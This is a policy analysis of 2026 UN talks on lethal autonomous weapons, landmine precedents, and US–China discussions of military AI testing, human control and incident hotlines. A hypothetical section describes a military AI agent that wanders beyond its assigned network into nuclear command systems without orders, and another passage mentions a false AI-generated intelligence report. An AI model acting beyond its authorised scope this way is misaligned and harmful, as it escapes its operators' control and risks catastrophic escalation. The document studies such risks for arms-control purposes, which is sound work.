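The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

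These cuts are some evidence against the idea that military powers embrace safety standards to avoid a ban. A safety certificate would cover reliability and predictability, and the United States and Russia resisted mentioning them even in a non-binding text.

### What each side wants

Campaigners want standards as well as a ban. Before the November conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots would prohibit any system that targets people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In *Box IV* (2026), the coalition asked for the draft's provisions on reviews and testing to become legally binding too.

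Austria, a leading advocate of a treaty, told a preparatory meeting in September that separate national interpretations could undermine the law and that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The meeting's statements are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to add two limits that go beyond existing law, which it sets out in ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

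- States would not develop or use autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- States would use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A bus that carried troops in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon, and a machine with an out-of-date target list might still attack it.

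The ICRC also wanted to keep the draft's testing requirements, because it regards them as essential to meaningful human control. It therefore sees safety practices as part of how a ban would work, not as a substitute for one.

At the same preparatory meeting, Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies. It also proposed, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily exchange information about how they carry out their legal duties.

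India warned against stigmatising new technologies but welcomed exchanges of good practice. Its position gives some support to the legitimation argument, because a government that wants to keep autonomous weapons has reason to prefer such exchanges if a ban would stigmatise the weapons and the exchanges would not.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state to determine, for each new weapon it develops or acquires, whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States, India and Israel are not, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

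A legal review differs from a safety certificate because a weapon's reliability does not determine whether it is lawful. A drone that often crashes harmlessly into the sea may be lawful, while a perfectly reliable drone may be unlawful if its designers programmed it to attack ambulances. Reviewers still need test results, because they must know how often a weapon confuses soldiers with civilians to judge whether it can distinguish them.

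Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its review or let an outsider conduct it, so a ministry's lawyers can approve the ministry's own weapon in secret. They may approve it only under certain conditions, such as for use at sea but not in a city. Anyone abroad who learned only that the weapon had passed wouldn't know about those limits.

Software updates create another difficulty. The December draft would require a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. France and the United States said in September that states still had to work out how to handle modified systems.

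### Voluntary standards and the 2026 summit

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, from November that year, lists ten measures, including legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

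The Political Declaration isn't legally binding, has no means of verification and puts no class of weapon off limits. The clearest limit in an earlier version was a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version omits it. Austria endorsed the declaration and kept campaigning for a treaty, so accepting voluntary standards doesn't have to weaken a government's support for a ban.

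The REAIM summits on military AI have produced further voluntary principles, but the two most important participants, the United States and China, have stopped endorsing them. Both backed the first summit's call to action in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final text but China did not. Neither joined the declaration at A Coruña in February 2026.

The Chinese delegate at A Coruña, Li Chijiang, nevertheless called for weapons to remain under human control at all times, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The newsletter also summarises a Beijing Daily reporter's view that Washington declined because it did not want rules to slow its armed forces, while Beijing found the principles vague and feared they would preserve the West's lead. He added that both worried about rivals breaking promises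 that nobody could verify. This is a Chinese journalist's interpretation, and his account of American motives in particular may be unfair. The concern about slowing down also applies more to a binding treaty than to a voluntary declaration.

### Whether a standard makes a weapon acceptable

The legitimation argument has three steps:

1. A safety standard implies that states may have any weapon that meets it.
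2. States share the means of meeting the standard, so more of them can build such weapons.
3. Once compliant weapons are common, governments lose interest in a ban.

Landmines are a good test case because states agreed on a standard first and a ban soon afterwards. In May 1996, CCW members agreed that anti-personnel mines must contain enough metal for a detector to find. At least 90% of mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup mechanism had to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Armies could still lay longer-lasting mines in areas they fenced, marked and guarded.

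Later events give the first step some support. In November 2024 the United States decided to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine had joined the later treaty banning them. American officials stressed that the mines depended on batteries and would become inert within two weeks.

They had made a similar argument in July 2023, when the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. The Pentagon said no more than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail to explode. It did not publish the tests, and earlier American failure rates for similar shells were several times higher.

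However, states may already use any weapon that the law doesn't forbid, so a standard does not create the legal permission. Mines that did not self-destruct, for example, were lawful before 1996. A two-tier treaty would also imply that states may have the weapons it regulates. The first step is therefore a better objection to standards without a ban than to standards in general.

There is less evidence for the second step. The 1996 rules promised members an exchange of equipment and information, but states that could not immediately build self-destructing mines could delay compliance for up to nine years. These mines also cost more than simple ones, which limited their appeal to poorer armies. The argument could fit AI better, because safety tests can also help engineers improve a weapon, and test software is cheap to copy.

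The third step fits the landmine case poorly. Campaigners thought the 1996 rules were far too weak. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 signed it that December. The number of countries producing the mines later fell from more than fifty to about a dozen.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed outside the ban but eventually joined the 1996 rules. In the 1997 negotiations on the ban, the United States asked to keep the self-destructing mines that protected its anti-tank mines, which were a type the 1996 rules allowed. Those rules may have given the five governments a respectable alternative to the ban. But the United States had such mines long before 1996, and all five might have refused the ban anyway.

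In a later case, opponents of a standard blocked it. Many states had banned cluster munitions in 2008 through a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. In 2011, CCW members considered a weaker protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed many newer ones. About fifty states rejected it, partly because it would have given international approval to weapons that the 2008 treaty banned. Their rejection protected the ban's authority, but it left countries outside the ban free to keep even their oldest cluster munitions.

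In October 1995, CCW members banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, without regulating them first and before armies had fielded them widely. Members also agreed to take precautions with other lasers, so armies may still use devices that dazzle people temporarily. Military powers could accept the ban partly because they gave up little and kept the alternatives, but they expect far more from autonomous weapons.

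Defenders of standards can reply that autonomous weapons are spreading anyway, and that untested ones endanger civilians now. How far they have spread is disputed. Human Rights Watch cites growing reports of their use in battle, while experts told the news agency DPA that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Anews points out that it is often impossible to tell from public information how far a person was involved in an attack. The defenders' reply is weaker where commanders decide to use a weapon because it tested well.

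Standards can also help prepare for a ban by giving negotiators definitions to reuse. The 1996 rules covered mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off, which left room for argument about mines with a second purpose. The 1997 treaty kept most of the definition but removed "primarily". The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" closely follows that wording. In September 2026 the experts agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, and a future ban could use their description.

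### Whether human control is a safety practice or a limit on use

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". The December draft combined the two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Italy noted that under the September text people may exercise control directly or indirectly, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods.

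Two governments could therefore truthfully certify that humans control their weapons but mean very different things by "control". In one army, an officer might approve every strike, while in the other an officer might choose a type of target and an area, launch the drone and learn hours later what it had hit.

The test used earlier to sort rules gives different results for different parts of human control. The rules below come from the December draft, except for the check on each target, which Russian and American delegates had cut from a later version.

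| Rule | Classification | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Train operators and keep a responsible chain of command | Safety practice | Time and money |
| Limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks | Limit on use | Longer or wider missions |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission | Limit on capability | Weapons that learn and adapt freely in combat |
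| Make the weapon possible to deactivate in time, or build in self-destruction | Mostly safety practice | Little, if self-destruction is enough |
| Have a person check each target that AI identifies | Limit on use | Attacks without a working link or time to check |

A requirement for an off-switch that works at all times is a problem for a drone that has lost its radio link. The wording on deactivation avoids this problem, because the drone could comply by destroying itself after an hour.

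Checking every target may take less work than it seems. The Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours, or about 21 people on duty throughout the day. For planned strikes, the army would mainly need more staff. But the same rule would prevent an attack by a drone that loses contact, or by a ship's defences with seconds to respond. A rushed check would avoid this problem, but the person might simply accept the machine's output, as the Patriot crews did.

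The draft's prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects depends on safety practice in another way, because armies mostly rely on testing to find out whether they can anticipate a weapon's effects. A false test report could therefore move a weapon from the prohibited tier to the permitted one.

### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In September, 76 states supported opening negotiations on one, by Human Rights Watch's count. They included 70 CCW members, a majority of the convention's membership. The convention's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work.

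*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that seven states proposed starting negotiations. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes most of the competing proposals.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
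| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | A binding treaty |
| The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni | Two years | A binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not stated | An instrument that might or might not be binding |
| United States | Five years | A non-binding agreement |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, such as the European Union, speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, but the consensus rule allowed a single state to block the agenda. An earlier Russian objection to observers had forced an entire annual meeting into informal talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the November talks,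 while the Americans had looked for a compromise.

The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", Thöni told AFP, so members settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). They gave the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus. The group can also recommend whether to make it binding, so members postponed settling their main disagreement. Any member could still block a binding text in 2028.

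Accounts differ on which countries opposed binding rules. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed and about 100 countries were in favour. The campaign group Lex International also counts India among the main opponents of negotiations, according to News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The Guardian's report also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of a binding law, and says China and Iran were willing to support a new protocol. But the American broadcaster NPR counted France and Germany among the countries seeking binding rules.

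Reports of France's and Germany's positions probably conflict because some treat support for negotiations as support for a binding result. In September, France said the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. By November, it wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. A reporter could describe that position as support for a treaty or as resistance to one. China's position is harder to judge because its September statement asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

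Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in favor of negotiating an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

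Some observers and former military officers now suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no state would have a veto. Governments banned landmines and cluster munitions that way. When campaigners proposed the same route five years earlier, diplomats warned that a ban would achieve little if the countries making autonomous weapons stayed out, as Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported.

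Both sides can find some evidence in the landmine ban. It reduced production and use even though the largest military powers never joined. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which was never bound by it.

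## United States and China exchange of AI testing practices

Neither the United States nor China joined the latest international declaration on military AI, but they have begun to discuss AI risks with each other. These talks are the nearest thing to safety-only reporting between rivals in AI. Experts from both countries have agreed on how armed forces should test AI, and the American government expects to exchange testing practices with China. The two presidents have also agreed that people should control some military decisions, which is a limit on use.

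### The unofficial agreement of December 2024

In December 2024, after nearly two years of work, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on testing military AI, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). They worked in a "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and former officials talk without committing their governments. Participants in earlier meetings had military, diplomatic, intelligence, legal and corporate backgrounds, and some came from Russia.

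The experts agreed on 22 practices, which *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* gives in more detail. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Among other things, armed forces should:

- plan the testing from the start of a project and test in conditions as close as possible to real use;
- keep testing until they retire the system, and test again before using it in a new environment;
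- find out how well operators can supervise the system under operational conditions;
- identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems, and use "red teams" that attack the design to expose its faults;
- take special care with weapons that keep learning after deployment, because these can end up in states nobody has tested.

Some of these practices address faults that have caused accidents. Retesting the Patriot for the conditions in Iraq might have exposed its overly broad criteria for identifying anti-radar missiles, and testing the system together with its crews might have shown that the crews trusted it too readily.

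The experts set no pass marks. For example, they want armies to keep the errors of generative AI in weapon control "within negligible limits", but each army would choose its own limits. One army might accept a serious error in every thousand uses and another in every million, and both could claim to follow the practice. The experts also don't require a test office independent of the weapons programme, or ask states to show each other test results. They say states should publish parts of their process, such as how they decide how rigorously to test a system, but only where national security allows.

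The experts left the hardest questions to governments, including whether any of the practices should become binding, how to enforce them, and whether anyone outside a country should investigate a serious accident there.

Parts of the list go beyond safety practice. The item on operators would leave targeting decisions to human commanders, which is a limit on use. CNAS's short summary omits this detail. The last item recommends "caution, pause, and review" until states have more experience with military AI. An army that followed this advice might have to hold back a weapon it was ready to field.

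The agreement shows that American and Chinese experts can settle on what good testing involves, which reviewers would need to know to judge a national report. It is weaker evidence of what armed forces would disclose, because the experts could write the list without revealing how any weapon had performed.

### Official statements from 2024 to 2026

U.S. and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays by Chinese scholars (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The countries' presidents have since discussed AI at several meetings. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. The table compares the two governments' accounts of three other meetings between the presidents. Most of the wording in its first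 two rows comes from Lonergan's article in *War on the Rocks* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Continued dialogue on AI and joint prevention of its misuse; AI must stay under human control |
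| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions, and AI must not be autonomous in major military actions | The countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

The 2024 statement by the two presidents requires only that a person make the decision to launch, so AI may still analyse warning data or recommend a launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. However, the presidents did not mention carrying out a launch. Scharre and Depp (2026) call China's commitment a valuable first step but think much work remains.

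Before the September 2026 summit, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of security incidents involving AI. The White House announced afterwards that the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese statements that Lonergan quotes still use "AI". One side could later cite the term "super intelligence" to argue that the dialogue covers only the most advanced models and not the simpler software in a drone.

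US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest account of the plan to exchange testing practices in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models ahead of release, and of ensuring that human judgment stays in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This sounds more like a plan for commercial models than for weapons, since armies do not release targeting software to the public. But armed forces also use commercial models, so some of the methods might apply to military AI.

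Bessent was describing an expectation. Press reports from Shenzhen nine days later quote the leaders on safeguards and human control but not on testing. Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

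Bessent described the understanding about military decisions in a television interview on 20 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included it in a written statement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi's more general remark about human control. That remark is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm that Xi accepted a rule about military action. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

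### What the Shenzhen understanding would limit

Bessent gave both a broader and a narrower description of the understanding. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

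Suppose an officer sends 200 drones across a border, and each drone then chooses its own target. The officer has followed the narrower rule because a human launched the operation, but the broader rule might require a human to take part in all 200 choices. The governments would also need to agree on what makes an operation major. One army might include any strike on foreign territory, while another might include only an invasion.

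Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". This is plausible for the narrower version, because few governments would want a machine to start a war without orders. Neither army gives up much by promising to prevent this, but the promise also changes little.

The broader version would affect competition directly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Waiting for a person would slow them down. It would also slow the United States, whose directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Each side would therefore have a reason to break the rule in a war, and the other could rarely tell from a strike whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

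### What an exchange on testing could cover

Exchanging methods would reveal the least. Each government could explain how it looks for dangerous behaviour in a model and when it repeats a test, much as the experts did in 2024. Each side would learn more about safety from the other's results. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) favour sharing the results of evaluations and red-team exercises, because these show what a model can do while revealing less about how its developers built it. They also suggest joint exercises in which each side watches how a model behaves in a controlled setting.

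Their suggestion works better for shared worries about commercial models than for weapons, because a rival could exploit a drone's failure rate without knowing its design. Shoker and colleagues also warn that tests give only a partial view of a large model, since testers can't try every prompt. Even an honest report that a model passed its tests would therefore leave some doubt.

American and Chinese experts disagree about whether to start with military systems. CNAS (2026) considers military AI the most tractable subject for talks, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua's CISS, recommends that the governments build on existing principles rather than rush into detailed military talks or technical cooperation, because strategic weapons are sensitive, verification is difficult and trust is lacking. CISS sees misuse of AI by non-state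 actors as the most promising first topic.

CNAS has the better argument about where the shared danger is greatest, but Sun's approach would require the two governments to reveal fewer secrets. They could discuss how to keep terrorists from using a commercial model and still disclose nothing about their own weapons. Honest reports would therefore be easier to obtain, but they would contain little about military AI.

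### Proposals for nuclear command systems

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a track 2 dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to the Straits Times' summary of them, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

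Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and health care, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. A shared definition would address an ambiguity that remains in the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the Shenzhen understanding.

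The table applies the earlier test for sorting rules to these proposals and to what the governments have said.

| Item | Classification | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 2024 testing practices | Safety practice | Time, money and some secrecy |
| Human responsibility for targeting, in the same list | Limit on use | Attacks on targets that only a machine has chosen |
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Limit on use | Launches that a machine decides on |
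| Dialogue, incident channel and exchange of testing practices | Safety practice | Some secrecy |
| Shenzhen understanding | Limit on use | Little or a lot, depending on "major" and "involved" |
| Sisson's rule and Jiang's red lines | Limit on use | Cyberattacks that AI starts on protected systems |
| Jiang's hotline | Safety practice | Some secrecy |

None of these items limits capability, so both countries could accept the whole table and keep every AI system they own.

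The US and Chinese presidents accepted a limit on the nuclear use of AI two years before Bessent spoke of exchanging testing practices. This was probably because neither wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so the limit required them to give up almost nothing and disclose nothing. The order of events is some evidence against the view that rivals agree on safety practice more easily than on restraint. A safety exchange can be harder to agree on than a limit if it requires a state to reveal more.

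### An AI agent in the wrong network

Suppose an American military AI agent is spying on the supply network of a Chinese base. It finds a route into a second network and starts trying passwords. Its operators don't know that this network carries orders to nuclear missile units. Chinese defenders notice the intrusion and have to decide within minutes whether the United States is trying to disable their missiles.

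Both governments want to avoid a nuclear war, so each has true information it wants the other to believe, though each also has information it wants to keep secret.

| | What it would want to report | What it would hide | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The agent had no orders to enter that network, and its operators are stopping it | The spying mission, the flaw that let the agent in, and any other agents still inside | Whether the activity stops, but not what the agent's orders were |
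| China | Its forces are not about to retaliate | How far the agent got, and how weak the network's defences were | Some movements of missile units, but not what happened inside the network |

A call from Washington would not prove much by itself, because an attacker would also call the intrusion an accident, to gain time. Chinese officials could ask the Americans to withdraw the agent and then watch their own network. If the activity continued, either the Americans were lying or they had lost control of the agent. If it stopped, the officials could be somewhat reassured, but the agent might have left hidden code behind.

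The Americans' account would also be more believable if they called to report the intrusion before the Chinese had noticed it, since an attacker would normally prefer to stay hidden. Shoker and colleagues suggest that a state can more convincingly blame an incident on a fault in its system if it has already disclosed that fault. But a cyber unit would be reluctant to tell China in advance how its agents go wrong, because Chinese defenders could use the information to stop them.

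At first the Americans might not know what had happened. Under Jiang's proposal, they could report that they were still investigating, which is safer than a confident denial that later proves false. Likewise, if China's defensive software had automatically struck back at an American network, the Chinese would want to tell Washington that nobody had ordered it.

Sisson's rule would not prevent this incident by itself, because the agent broke it without any human deciding to attack the nuclear network. To follow the rule, the United States would have to build agents that stay inside their assigned network and test them thoroughly. This limit on use therefore depends on safety practice, and a government could sign it sincerely but lack the technical means to comply.

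The red line also requires each side to know which networks to avoid. China could give the United States a list, but American planners could also use it to choose targets in a war. Without a list, an agent might not recognise a nuclear network until it was inside. The two governments could agree to keep autonomous agents out of all military networks, but they would give up a great deal of useful spying.

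### Hotlines and naval rules

Lonergan argues that such agreements make more sense as confidence-building measures than as arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification.

The Cold War offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments added centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. That interference was deliberate, so there was no accident to explain, and a hotline does not itself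 give the other side a reason to stop.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at sea. For example, crews had to keep clear of each other and could not simulate attacks by aiming their weapons at a passing ship. These rules limited how captains could use their ships to intimidate the other side. Compliance was easy to judge because the crew on the other ship could see what happened. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints.

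A country that suffers a cyber intrusion can see part of it but may not know who sent the agent or whether anyone ordered the attack. Some failures of military AI would leave no trace abroad. Lonergan mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. If an error like this stays inside one country's warning system, the other country may never learn of it. Governments setting up an incident channel would need to decide whether they must report such near misses.

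Lonergan also has doubts, because states can easily abandon voluntary measures and negotiations can become an end in themselves. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. But Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept exchanging information about missile launches with the United States during its war in Ukraine. This difference fits the argument from shared interest, since data about Russian forces could help an enemy, while advance notice of a test launch protects Russia from a mistaken response.

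The existing military hotline between Washington and Beijing has a poor record. Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials will not communicate until their leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. An AI incident in a nuclear command system might leave only minutes to respond. China could reduce this delay by authorising duty officers to acknowledge a message and pass it on without waiting for instructions.

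Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings modelled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if officials meet on a fixed schedule, keep the subject narrow and get something useful from them. However, politics can easily interrupt the schedule. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

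An AI incident channel would at least let the United States and China each check how quickly the other responds. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline test it every hour. American and Chinese officers could exchange unannounced test messages about an imaginary incident and record the reply times. The tests would reveal nothing about either country's weapons, and neither government could falsely claim to have replied.
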